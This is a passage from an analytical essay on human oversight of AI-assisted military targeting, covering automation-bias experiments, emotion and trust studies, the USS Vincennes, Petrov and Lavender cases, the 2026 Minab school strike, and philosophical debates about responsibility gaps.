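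Soldiers might be harder to sway than students and online volunteers. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age who had also attended university. The public data came from a 2022 survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, which Horowitz and Kahn (2023) reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*.

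Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's, using the shape of its wings and tail. They then usually received a recommendation from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The experimenters made the recommendation right or wrong at random. The main analysis covers AI advice in the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer against a guide.

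Cadets switched to wrong advice in 3.9% of these trials and the public in 9.0%. Both figures are low partly because they include trials in which the advice was right. Kahn and colleagues estimate that, in only the trials with wrong advice, cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and skill at the task.

Kahn and colleagues found similar rates of algorithm aversion in the two groups, 44.4% of trials for cadets and 45.1% for the public. They conclude that both groups rejected good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice, and that whatever protected the cadets from automation bias did not reduce their aversion.

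This conclusion is doubtful because the analysis seems to include trials in which the AI only confirmed the cadet's first answer. Cadets completed 2,360 trials. About 44% of these involved AI advice and half were easy, so there were roughly 519 easy trials with advice, and the analysis contains 516. If so, a cadet who kept a correct answer after the AI agreed with it would count as having rejected correct advice. Cadets were right 77% of the time in practice rounds, so most of their 229 supposed rejections could be such cases.

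*More Isn't Always Better* (2026), a study of advice from several AI systems at once, uses a better measure. For cases in which the person and the AI initially disagreed, it measures how often people switched to a correct AI answer and how often they kept their own correct answer. The West Point data have not been analysed this way, so the similar rates of aversion are weak evidence about whether cadets ignore good advice.

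The difference in automation bias is more convincing, but its cause is uncertain. Kahn and colleagues suspect that West Point's training, including its teaching about AI, helped, but they acknowledge that they can't prove it. The cadets differed from the public in many other ways. More of them were men (72%, against 43% of the public), more studied science or engineering, and they took the survey three years later, when AI tools were much more common. They were also better at the task. The public's accuracy in practice was 52%, about what guessing would achieve, and someone who is guessing loses little by taking advice. The difference in automation bias remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, so skill is unlikely to explain all of it.

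Horowitz and Kahn's larger survey offers some support for the idea that knowledge of AI helps. They estimated that people with the least background in AI switched their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Cadets knew more about AI than the comparison group, so on this pattern they would tend to switch less often. But when Kahn and colleagues analysed the two groups together, AI background did not predict who followed wrong advice.

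General trust in AI didn't predict over-reliance either. Cadets and the public had almost identical trust scores (0.61 and 0.59 on a 0-to-1 scale), although the public followed wrong advice about twice as often. Cadets were more likely to find AI exciting, but also more likely to worry about its dangers, and on balance they disagreed that AI is more accurate than people. People seem able to be enthusiastic about a technology and still be cautious about a particular recommendation, so a commander can't identify over-reliant analysts by asking who likes AI.

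Cadets also paid more attention than the public to how well tested their adviser was said to be. They switched in 8.5% of trials when the experimenters described the adviser, human or AI, as extensively tested, and in 4.6% when they described it as still undergoing testing. For the public, the figures were 11.7% and 11.4%. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of calibrated trust. It at least suggests that cadets listened to claims about reliability. In this experiment, the claims did not predict whether the advice was right, because the experimenters randomised that under both descriptions. In a real headquarters, such claims would be only as good as the testing behind them.

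The cadets were not yet officers, and they were not under fire or pressed for an answer. They completed a survey that typically took 12 minutes, for a small amount of course credit. The design also couldn't detect errors of omission, which may be the more serious problem for an analyst who looks only at the sites that software has flagged.

Even the public followed bad advice much less often here than in Holbrook and colleagues' simulation. The experiments counted trials differently, but a likely reason is that participants here could check an aircraft's wings and tail against a guide, while Holbrook's participants could not look again at a symbol that had disappeared. If so, Christo's analyst is in the worse position, like Holbrook's participants, because the analyst can't read the dialect and has to trust the translation of "launching soon".

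### Looking for the feeling behind reliance

Neither experiment tested whether an emotion caused anyone to follow bad advice. Kahn and colleagues measured attitudes and whether participants changed their answers. Holbrook and colleagues measured confidence and opinions of the robot, and they say that their task was not particularly stressful. Researchers would need to measure fear, liking or relief before attributing these results to them.

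Merritt (2011), in *Affective Processes in Human–Automation Interactions*, observed that earlier research had focused on factors such as perceived reliability and largely neglected users' moods and emotions. A later dissertation, *Emotional Tides in the Sea of Automation*, tried to make people feel happy, interested, angry, sad or afraid before they screened X-ray images with an automated aid. It produced some of these emotions but found no significant relationship between them and trust in the aid or reliance on it. People's general willingness to trust strongly predicted their initial trust in the aid.

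This is evidence against the idea that anger or fear automatically makes an operator trust a machine more or less. But the emotions were incidental, because the experimenters induced them separately from the task. An analyst's fear that the next rocket will kill someone is integral to the decision and might have a different effect.

Relief is the feeling that would best explain why someone stops checking once a score appears. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) provides indirect evidence. Participants rated their feelings before and after a set of moral dilemmas. Some saw answers from an AI, some from an AI that gave reasons and some from other people, while a control group saw none. Negative feelings rose slightly, by a similar amount in every group. If AI advice eases the discomfort of a hard moral choice, the effect was too small or too brief for this study to detect. A rating at the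 end of the task could easily miss brief relief when the advice arrived.

Researchers already have the tools for a better test. *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024) combined trust questionnaires with a standard list of 20 positive and negative feelings, and *More Isn't Always Better* asked participants whether the AI had seemed pushy. Researchers could ask participants about relief and fear immediately after each recommendation, then record whether they opened the evidence before deciding. Until researchers run a similar experiment with military analysts, the claim that relief leads them to over-rely on software is plausible but rests mostly on inference.

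### Should a military system display emotion?

Designers can also try to influence trust by making a system seem to have feelings. *Anger Speaks Louder?* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested this by giving 147 people moral dilemmas, such as whether to let a hostage die or pay a ransom that would allow a guerrilla group to commit more violence. After participants chose, an AI assistant argued against their choice in unemotional language. The assistant's speech balloon moved in a way that suggested anger for one group and sadness for another, and didn't move for a third.

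Participants rated their certainty on a scale from −3 to 3. Those who saw the angry balloon moved an average of 0.81 points away from their original position, compared with 0.45 for the sad balloon and 0.34 for the plain one. Between 9% and 18% of participants changed their decision, depending on the dilemma. The effect of anger was small, but participants who saw the angry balloon also agreed only weakly that the assistant seemed angry.

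The assistant's anger affected participants' certainty, but the three groups reported similar trust in the assistant. Participants also judged its influence on them poorly. Men reported more influence from the angry assistant than women did, but the anger shifted men's and women's certainty about equally. An officer who feels unaffected by a system's tone could therefore be mistaken.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that an angry AI could help people who hold rigid positions, and a commander who is too sure of a target might benefit from some doubt. But the assistant in their study opposed whatever the participant had chosen. Because its anger added pressure but no evidence, it would have weakened a sound decision as readily as a bad one.

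Apologies raise a similar problem. In *Trust repair in human-agent teams*, Kox, Kerstholt and colleagues (2021) had 66 people, mostly students, play a soldier in a video game with a robot adviser that failed to warn them of an enemy. Participants' ratings of trust recovered most when the robot both expressed regret and explained the error. When it explained the error without expressing regret, trust did not recover significantly. However, the participants who received both had lost more trust before the apology, so they had more to regain. The apology also had no detectable effect on participants' willingness to follow the robot's next piece of advice.

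In *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams* (Kox, Siegling and Kerstholt, 2022), 64 civilians and 65 Dutch military personnel watched videos of a house search guided by a drone. The drone wrongly declared an area clear, and the searcher encountered a thief or a smoking bomb. For half the participants, the drone then said that its camera signal or object detection had been faulty and added, "I am sorry this put you in danger." Among civilians, trust recovered by 0.80 points on a six-point scale with the apology and 0.34 without it. Among military personnel, the apology made no significant difference. Some of them explained that people in the military normally admit "I was wrong" without saying "I am sorry."

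The study had 65 participants, so it could have missed a modest effect on soldiers. Its trust scale is also a problem because it combines statements like "The drone provides good advice" with ones like "The drone cares about my wellbeing". An apology could raise the total trust score by making the drone seem kinder, even if nobody thought its advice had improved.

Both groups trusted the drone more when it stated its certainty, for example by declaring an area clear "with 70% certainty". This is a better way to earn trust, provided the percentages are accurate, because it gives people a reason to be more careful with less certain recommendations. The study didn't test whether participants were more careful with them.

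A military system should therefore admit its errors and explain them, but it should not express regret or anger. Knowing that an infrared camera failed helps a soldier decide when to doubt the drone again. An apology doesn't help with that decision or make the camera more reliable. Warnings are a harder case, since an urgent alarm can frighten people and still be useful. An alarm that a child may be inside a building is justified if its urgency depends on how likely that is.

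## Fear, grief and time pressure in human oversight

Human oversight of a targeting system does little good unless the overseer can stop a wrong decision. To do that, an analyst has to notice that something doesn't fit, doubt the recommendation, have time to check it, and dare to refuse or delay. If any of these doesn't happen, the mistake gets through. If each had an independent 80% chance of happening, the analyst would stop only 41% of wrong recommendations (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

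Mild anxiety can help Christo's analyst notice an odd detail, while boredom lets attention drift and strong fear narrows it to the threat. Doubt often begins as unease, before the analyst can say what is wrong. Dread of harm to civilians can strengthen that doubt, but anger tends to weaken it because angry people feel more certain, as Lerner and colleagues explain in their review. Grief is less predictable and can make people reluctant to cause more deaths, eager for revenge, or glad to hand the decision to someone else.

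A frightened analyst may believe there is one minute left when there are ten. Refusing is also socially difficult. Compassion can give an analyst a reason to refuse anyway, while loyalty to comrades and fear of a commander's anger are reasons to stay quiet.

### USS Vincennes: the altitude nobody checked

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's combat system, Aegis, tracked aircraft by radar and displayed the results to the crew. It did not identify types of aircraft or recommend an attack, so it did much less than Maven. The crew acted on false beliefs even though the system's data were correct. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) reconstructs the seven minutes of the flight from the ship's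 data tapes and the crew's testimony.

The Vincennes was already fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airport. One of the ship's guns jammed, and the ship turned so sharply that books and equipment fell off the desks in the combat information centre. Intelligence reports had warned of an attack around the Fourth of July. A year earlier, an Iraqi aircraft had mistakenly hit another American ship, the USS Stark.

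| | What Aegis recorded just before firing | What the ship reported afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | About 12,400 feet, climbing | 7,800 feet, descending |
| Speed | About 380 knots | 445 knots |
| Identification signal | A code of a type that any aircraft can send | A military code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters |

A crewman probably misidentified the airliner because he left his equipment reading signals from the area around the airport for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew towards the ship. The equipment apparently picked up a military aircraft on the ground, and he announced an F-14. One officer jumped up and said the aircraft might be commercial. Captain Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge this, but nobody followed it up.

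The mistake about altitude is harder to explain. When the aircraft was about 15 nautical miles away, another crewman began reporting that it was descending. He repeated this whenever the circuit was free, and was shouting by the end. The readout at his own station would have shown the altitude rising, as would the one in front of the officer who advised the captain on air defence. That officer did not check it. He testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything", because he reacted to people he knew to be reliable. The captain was concentrating on the gunboats and relied on this officer. The large screens in front of them could not display altitude.

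A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist suggested that the crewman had unconsciously distorted the data to fit what he expected, which the inquiry calls "scenario fulfillment". Stress and fatigue would have made this more likely. The explanation is plausible, but the two specialists arrived after the hearings had closed, and nobody had measured the crew's fear. The inquiry also considered a simpler possibility, that the crewman had confused altitude with range, which really was falling. One supervisor also misremembered the altitude as 7,800 feet, which the airliner reached 33 seconds after the missiles hit it. Admiral Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, at first told the public that the plane had been diving, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

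The crew of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, saw the same aircraft climbing. Some of them thought it was an airliner, and their captain judged it was no threat. The comparison is rough because the aircraft was not flying towards the Sides, so the frigate's crew had less reason to be afraid but also less evidence of an attack.

The officers on the Vincennes never looked at the altitude that Aegis displayed. Kahn and colleagues treat the case as algorithm aversion, which is not quite right, because the officers didn't weigh the Aegis data and reject it. The inquiry concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied on the system alone. But an officer had to look for the altitude on a small readout, while he couldn't avoid hearing the shouting.

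Emotion may not have been decisive, however. Local guidance required ships to label every aircraft coming from Iran "unknown assumed enemy". Crowe thought the crew would probably have shot down the aircraft even without the F-14 report, because it would still have carried that label and not responded to the ship's warnings. If Crowe was right, a calm crew following the same guidance could also have shot it down. But General Crist, who led US forces in the region, thought the report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal.

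The captain had permission to fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away, but he waited for more than a minute because it was giving off no radar signals. Nobody used that time to check its altitude, so the delay didn't help the passengers. The Navy later promised better displays and psychological testing for Aegis operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. The displays were probably more useful, because even a very stable officer needs to see the right information.

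### Stanislav Petrov and the five missiles

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre near Moscow when a satellite system reported an American missile launch, followed by four more. He told his superiors it was a false alarm. In 1999, he told the Washington Post that he'd had "a funny feeling in my gut". Sunlight reflected from clouds had apparently triggered the alerts.

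He also had reasons to doubt the warning. He expected a real American attack to involve hundreds of missiles, not five. He did not fully trust the new system, and ground radar showed nothing. Even so, he later put the odds that the attack was real at about even. Most of this comes from interviews he gave years afterwards, when he knew he had been right, so both the feeling and the reasons may seem clearer in his retelling than they were at the time.

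Trusting instinct over a machine, as Petrov is often praised for doing, would have been useless on the Vincennes, where the machine correctly contradicted the officers' instincts. Petrov's situation was also tense, because Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier and relations with the United States were terrible.

The two cases differ partly in how people used their feelings. Petrov's unease led him to compare the warning with other evidence. On the Vincennes, the officers' alarm led them to treat ambiguous facts as confirmation. These included the aircraft's silence and its position three or four miles from the centre of a 20-mile-wide air corridor. Someone reasoning as Petrov did might have asked how likely an attack was to begin with. According to the inquiry, more than 1,000 commercial flights crossed the Gulf area each week, and there was no record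 of Iranian F-14s bombing ships.

Petrov's estimate of a one in two chance that the attack was real was probably too pessimistic. Suppose the chance of an American attack on any given night was 1 in 100,000, and the chance of a serious false alarm from a new system was 1 in 1,000. An alarm would then be about 100 times more likely to be false than real, even before he considered that the system had reported only five missiles.

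Waiting also carried different risks for the two men. Captain Rogers believed that an attacker could hit his ship within a minute or so. Petrov could expect ground radar to confirm or refute the warning within minutes, and other people would decide whether to retaliate. But if he was wrong, he would have left them even less time to decide. His duty was to pass on what the system reported, so he needed courage as well as doubt to call it a false alarm. The Vincennes officer who suggested a commercial aircraft also spoke up, but he had less authority and less time than Petrov.

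### Lavender: approval in twenty seconds

In April 2024, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham described Lavender, an AI-based system that the Israeli military used to identify suspected militants in Gaza. His report for +972 Magazine and Local Call relied on six intelligence officers who had worked with such systems during the war, according to Progressive Hub, which republished it. The Guardian published its own account of their testimony the same day. The officers said that, at its peak, Lavender had marked 37,000 people as potential targets.

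*'The machine did it coldly'* (McKernan and Davies, 2024) quotes an officer who told the Guardian that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. He said that everyone there, including him, had lost people in the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, and that the machine "did it coldly", which "made it easier".

The officer had a reasonable worry, since grief for a friend has no bearing on whether a particular man belongs to Hamas. But he compared the machine only with a grieving soldier, not with a colleague who had lost nobody or a team whose members checked one another's work. It is also unclear whether the machine made the analysis easier, which may have helped, or made it easier to approve a death, which may have removed some of the hesitation that could have led him to look again.

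People's anger can still affect how an unemotional machine is used, for example if a furious official lowers its threshold. One officer quoted in Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza* described pressure for quantity, saying that superiors shouted at them to "bring us more targets".

An officer said that he would spend about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to make sure that the person was male. Longreads (2024), which excerpted Abraham's report, also quotes the description of human reviewers as a "rubber stamp". According to Abraham, the military knew that Lavender was wrong in about 10% of cases. Checking someone's sex can't detect most such errors, because it doesn't distinguish a wrongly identified man from a correctly identified one. It also doesn't reveal who else is in the building. The Conversation describes a related system that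 reportedly alerted the military when marked men returned home, often to their families.

Checking 37,000 people at 20 seconds each would take about 206 hours, which 26 people could finish in one eight-hour shift. At half an hour each, it would take 18,500 hours, or more than 2,300 shifts. The head of an Israeli intelligence unit had earlier written of a "human bottleneck" in finding and approving targets, but this bottleneck is also where reviewers have a chance to catch mistakes.

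The Israeli military rejected this account. It told the Guardian that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives it may attack. Two Israeli academics, Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, say that such tools contribute only to a preliminary stage, after which senior intelligence officers and lawyers examine the targets and sometimes reject them. In *Expedient or Reckless?*, Elliott suggests that the military was describing how the process was supposed to work, while the officers were describing what happened in the first weeks of the war. He notes that the military did not explicitly deny the 20-second checks.

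Elliott, a war crimes researcher, doubts that the later checks could have been careful. The air force reported attacking 3,600 targets in about 100 hours, or 36 an hour. He guesses that ten lawyers were available at any one time, which would have given them nearly 17 minutes per target. That might be enough to re-approve a known rocket site, but hardly enough for an apartment building full of families. In a reply, Cox, a former military lawyer, objected that not every target needs a lawyer's review and that anonymous sources may be biased or poorly informed.

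The testimony is therefore good evidence that some officers felt their approval was a formality, but much weaker evidence of how many strikes went ahead without a serious check. If later reviewers did examine every target, the 20-second approval was less dangerous than it sounds. But each reviewer may have been less careful because someone else would check the target or already had. One officer said he had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval", so he can't have expected his own doubts to matter much.

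### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths, while Iranian state media reported 182. The school was less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. According to Air Force Times, it had once been inside the base's perimeter, but satellite images show that a wall separated the two by 2016.

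A preliminary Pentagon investigation found that the United States was responsible for the strike on the Iranian school and that outdated targeting data may have been the cause, according to a Washington Post report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The role of AI is less certain. Maven suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, according to The Decoder. In March, Semafor's sources blamed people, not AI. By September, Bloomberg had reported that officials involved in an unpublished Pentagon review saw over-reliance on AI as one cause, along with flawed intelligence, old satellite images and staff cuts. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) relays these findings, but its headline makes AI sound like the only cause.

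Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). In October, the Pentagon had still not published its inquiry or settled what part AI had played. Retired general David Petraeus said he believed a human had made the final decision. He may well be right, but a person who makes the final decision can still rely too heavily on AI, for example by approving a site that software recommended on the basis of an old file.

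Reports differ on where oversight failed. According to Semafor, reviewers who had only outdated information would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, says that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier and left a note, but others missed it, partly because the military's systems didn't share information. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* cites CNN's sources, who say that alerts in the targeting software repeatedly warned people to re-verify old intelligence, and that people ignored them for "expediency".

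These accounts could all be true of different people. An analyst may have seen the change, a later reviewer may never have seen the analyst's note, and someone else may have decided there was no time to update the file. The workload was also growing. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* reports that officials added hundreds of locations to the lists of potential targets in the weeks before the war.

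No reviewer seems to have spoken publicly about their state of mind. They may have been exhausted, excited about the start of the war or afraid of delaying it, but a calm and conscientious reviewer could also have relied on an old file and approved the school as a target. Minab is therefore evidence about data and haste, but not yet about emotion. Leaders might have learned more from a standard intelligence review of the strike, but Cohen reported for CNN in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that they had held off for months on ordering one.

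The House's Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission held a hearing on the wider problem on 16 September 2026. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses warned that human approval might not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI. This is a useful reply to Petraeus, because whether a person approved the strike matters less than whether that person had a realistic chance of rejecting it. The five witnesses listed in the commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) came from advocacy groups, research institutes and a university. None represented the Pentagon, so the hearing was better suited to examining the general risk than to establishing what the Minab reviewers had seen.

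The American command for the region has since tightened its procedures and begun using more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). Software that compares old and new images could well have detected the wall in Minab, and it doesn't get tired. But if CNN's sources are right, the existing software already warned people about old data. Another warning will help only if someone has to resolve it before a strike can go ahead.

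### When should doubt stop a strike?

Most doubts about a fairly accurate system will be mistaken, but they can still be worth acting on. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations and 100 are wrong, the error rate that Abraham reported for Lavender. An analyst feels uneasy about 60 of the 100 wrong ones and 180 of the 900 right ones, so only a quarter of the 240 doubts are justified. Checking them all at 20 minutes each would take the analyst and colleagues 80 hours and could prevent up to 60 wrongful attacks.

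Whether to pause depends on what waiting would cost. Roughly, a pause is worthwhile if

p × q × H > C

where p is the chance that the target is wrong, q is the chance that a check would reveal this, H is the harm of a wrongful strike and C is the expected harm from waiting. Suppose a reviewer had thought there was a 1% chance that the building in Minab was no longer military, and that a new satellite image had an even chance of revealing the mistake. With about 150 lives at stake, the check would have saved 0.75 lives on average. A day's delay in hitting one building on a naval base would probably have cost much less, unless the building was important to the opening attack.

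On the Vincennes, a delay of several minutes could have been disastrous if the aircraft had been hostile. But checking the altitude took only a few seconds, so even a slight doubt justified it. Overseers should often ask which check they have time for, rather than whether to strike.

An analyst should therefore be able to pause a strike because of a feeling alone, if the threat allows time for a check. The analyst shouldn't have to explain the feeling first, since the check may reveal the reason for it. After the check, the decision should rest on the evidence, as it should for the commander who dreads killing the family above the rocket launcher. If serious doubt remains about whether someone is a civilian, Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to treat that person as one.

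Feelings should have less power to start an attack than to stop one. The fear on the Vincennes was also a kind of doubt, about whether the approaching aircraft was harmless. But acting on a mistaken doubt about a target usually causes a delay, whereas acting on a mistaken fear can kill an airliner full of people. The exception is a threat so close that waiting is as dangerous as firing. A captain then has to act on incomplete evidence, so it is more important to have the best evidence in plain view.

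Speed makes doubt less informative as well as harder to act on. An analyst who sees a file for 20 seconds may never reach the detail that would have caused unease. Suppose that, because of haste, the analyst doubts only 20 of 100 wrong recommendations instead of 60, but still doubts 180 of the 900 right ones. Only 20 of the 200 doubts are then justified, which is 10%, the same rate as choosing recommendations to check at random. A commander could conclude from those results that human doubt is useless, when they were poor because the analyst had too little time to read the file.

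Speed also makes refusal harder. When an analyst has hundreds of targets to review each day rather than three, a pause delays many strikes instead of one, and the analyst has to justify the delay to people who are demanding more targets. According to Lawfare, AI can increase the number of targets each operator can engage, but it also spreads the effects of bad data faster. An army that adds targets without adding reviewers is therefore likely to weaken oversight even if the system's error rate stays the same.

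Faster machines need not lead to faster approvals. If software reduces two hours of analysis to ten minutes, an army can use the saved time to attack more targets or to examine each one more carefully. Admiral Crowe said that Aegis's long-range radar normally gave operators more time to make considered judgements, an advantage that the Vincennes lost by fighting so close to an airfield.

Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, argues that Western armed forces can't keep their current standard of oversight while selecting targets at machine speed. He wants allied governments to agree in advance on which judgements must remain human. In British doctrine, he explains, a legal adviser considers whether the force could lawfully strike a target, while a policy adviser considers whether it should. Unease is often about the second question, for instance when a strike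 would be lawful but would turn a whole town against the people who ordered it. An analyst may sense this before being able to express it in terms that fit a legal checklist.

When a ship has seconds to stop a missile, its defences have to act at machine speed, so people have to consider any doubts earlier, when they decide where and when to switch the defences on. But armies choose the pace at which they attack buildings that have stood in the same place for years. If they choose a pace that leaves 20 seconds for each approval, they can't fairly cite the person who clicked "approve" as evidence of human control.

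## Guilt, blame and the feeling of being responsible

People's feelings of responsibility are a poor guide to how responsible they are. Suppose the strike on the community centre kills Christo, who turns out to have been a civilian delivering food. The analyst who confirmed Christo's rating in three minutes may feel terrible about his death for years, while the developer who set the threshold at seven may never hear of him.

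In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, Danaher distinguishes three meanings of being responsible for a harm: causing it, deserving blame for it, and having to pay compensation or undergo punishment. All three usually apply to a drunk driver who injures a pedestrian. According to Devitt (2022), who writes about military AI, people deserve blame only if they understood the situation, could have acted differently and were free to decide. People who acted on wrong information are excused unless they kept themselves ignorant.

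Feeling responsible means feeling that an outcome was one's own doing and that one has to answer for it. The duty translator, who was ill that day, might feel responsible for Christo's death without being responsible. A commander who knew that the translation was unreliable and had time to check it is responsible even if he does not feel responsible.

A person who causes a wrongful death can feel guilt about the act, shame about themselves, and remorse, which is close to guilt but centres on the victim and the wish to undo the act. The philosopher Bernard Williams added agent-regret, the pain of having caused harm without being at fault. His example was a lorry driver who accidentally runs over a child. Other people will rightly tell the driver that he isn't to blame, but they would think less of him if he agreed too easily and felt no worse than a bystander.

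An analyst who checked everything and was still wrong has reason for agent-regret but not for guilt. The two can feel much the same, so an investigator shouldn't treat an analyst's distress as a confession. A commander also shouldn't try to talk the analyst out of feeling anything. Agent-regret might lead the analyst to ask what happened to Christo's family, which is decent whoever was at fault.

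### Strawson on resentment

In his 1962 essay "Freedom and Resentment", the philosopher P. F. Strawson argued that holding people responsible partly consists of feeling certain emotions towards them. If someone treads on your hand, it hurts as much whether they did it by accident or on purpose, but you resent it only if they showed you ill will or indifference. Onlookers may feel indignation, and the person who did it may feel guilt. Strawson called these feelings reactive attitudes, because they are reactions to the goodwill or ill will people show one another.

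People stop resenting someone for two kinds of reason. The person may have an excuse, such as not having seen your hand, or may be someone it makes little sense to resent at all, such as a small child, whom others try to teach, treat or manage instead. Weapons are an extreme case of the second kind. Christo's mother may hate the drone that killed him, but the drone had no attitude towards him, and the army can only repair or scrap it.

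Oimann and Tollon argue in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* that disputes about responsibility for AI partly repeat an older dispute about how much attitudes such as guilt and resentment matter. If being responsible mainly means having to explain a death and put things right, a defence ministry can be responsible without feeling anything. But if it also means being able to feel guilt and being a fair target of resentment, only people can be responsible.

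Strawson's account needs a way to tell when blame is mistaken. Christo's family may resent the analyst simply because the analyst's name is the only one they know. Their resentment shows that they hold the analyst responsible, but whether they are right depends on what the analyst knew and could have done.

### Sparrow's responsibility gap

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. It has made no mistake. It may have calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, and Sparrow asks who should face trial here. His argument runs roughly as follows:

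1. An army may use a weapon only if someone can justly answer for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers can't, because they built the weapon to make choices that they could not predict.
3. The commander can't, because the commander's orders did not determine whom it would attack.
4. The weapon can't, because nobody can meaningfully punish a machine.
5. It is therefore wrong to use such weapons.

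Sparrow supports the first premise by appealing to respect. He argues that killing people without anyone answering for it treats them like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who decided on their deaths and why. He also warns that wars would become much worse if nobody could prosecute the crimes committed in them. He allows for occasional accidents that are nobody's fault, so he objects to weapons that typically leave nobody to hold responsible.

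The second and third premises depend on a demanding idea of autonomy. The aircraft in Sparrow's example acts on something like its own beliefs and values, and he says that ordinary "fire and forget" weapons raise no new ethical problem. The argument therefore doesn't apply directly to a ship-defence gun, and even less to Maven. He also accepts that requiring a person to approve each attack would avoid the problem for a while, though he expects combat to become too fast to keep that person involved.

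Even for Sparrow's aircraft, the third premise is doubtful. A man who lets a dangerous dog loose in a playground can't excuse himself by saying that the dog chose whom to bite. Similarly, a commander who sends an unpredictable weapon over a town has chosen to put the people there at risk. The commander may not deserve the same blame as someone who ordered the massacre, but it doesn't follow that the commander deserves none.

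Danaher adds a psychological problem, though he is writing about everyday robots rather than military ones and doesn't object to their use. He argues that people who suffer harm look for a culprit, and that robots will cause more and more harm. But robots can't deserve punishment, and their makers often won't have intended the harm or been reckless or grossly negligent. People will then want to punish someone when nobody deserves it, which he calls a retribution gap. He cites experiments in which people punish rule-breakers even when they lose out by doing so, and others in which they base the punishment on what the offender deserves rather than on what would deter others.

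Compensation is easier to arrange than punishment, because an insurance fund can pay Christo's family without anyone proving fault, while punishment requires a guilty person. The wish to punish doesn't justify punishing anyone, and bereaved families have always had to live with some deaths that were nobody's fault. But an army under public pressure may punish whoever is easiest to blame.

### A commander approves a wrong recommendation

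The usual official answer to Sparrow is that people remain responsible. The Lieber Institute's *Responsible AI Symposium* quotes a principle the US Department of Defense adopted in 2020, that human beings should "remain responsible for the development, deployment, use, and outcomes" of its AI. An article in The Cove, an Australian Army publication, points out that commanders must already answer for AI recommendations from systems they did not build.

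The legal doctrine of command responsibility makes commanders liable for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and did not take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. Software can't commit a crime, so the doctrine doesn't fit it well. But a commander who approves a strike can be to blame for that decision even if the doctrine doesn't apply. How much blame the commander deserves for Christo's death depends on what happened before the approval.

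| What happened | Who is to blame | What the commander should feel |
|---|---|---|
| The commander had the message retranslated and sent a drone to look, and the evidence still pointed to an attack | Possibly nobody | Agent-regret |
| The commander had an hour but approved the strike in 20 seconds, knowing that 10% of such recommendations were wrong | The commander | Guilt |
| Superiors demanded so many targets that nobody had more than 20 seconds for each | Mainly the superiors, but also the commander if objecting was a realistic option | Perhaps some guilt |
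| The developer concealed a fault that made the ratings unreliable | The developer | Agent-regret, and anger at the developer |

Only the first case may leave nobody to blame, and Sparrow allows for that kind of accident. The moral gap therefore looks small for software that advises people. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) goes further and argues that autonomous AI causes no responsibility gap either. This claim is harder to judge for a machine that acts on its own reasons, like Sparrow's aircraft.

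The gap in criminal law is larger. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, and *Countering the humans vs AWS narrative and the inevitable accountability gaps* (2025) points out that accidents without either fall outside the definitions. Heller, whom the article answers, compares these accidents with soldiers' mistakes, which can also leave nobody criminally responsible. The comparison is fair for a single strike. But suppose the hurried commander approves 1,000 recommendations, 10% of which are wrong. The commander can foresee about 100 wrongful attacks, yet in each case can truthfully say that the target was probably a fighter. A court that examines one strike at a time may find no knowledge of wrongdoing, while an inquiry into the whole campaign could find recklessness.

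Champagne and Tonkens propose in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* that a high-ranking person accept "blank check" responsibility in advance for whatever autonomous weapons do. This would give families somebody to address, and a general whose career depended on a weapon might insist on testing it properly. But volunteering for blame doesn't make a person deserve it. In the first case in the table, the general would suffer for an accident that nobody could have prevented. Resigning or apologising to the family might be reasonable, but a prison sentence would not.

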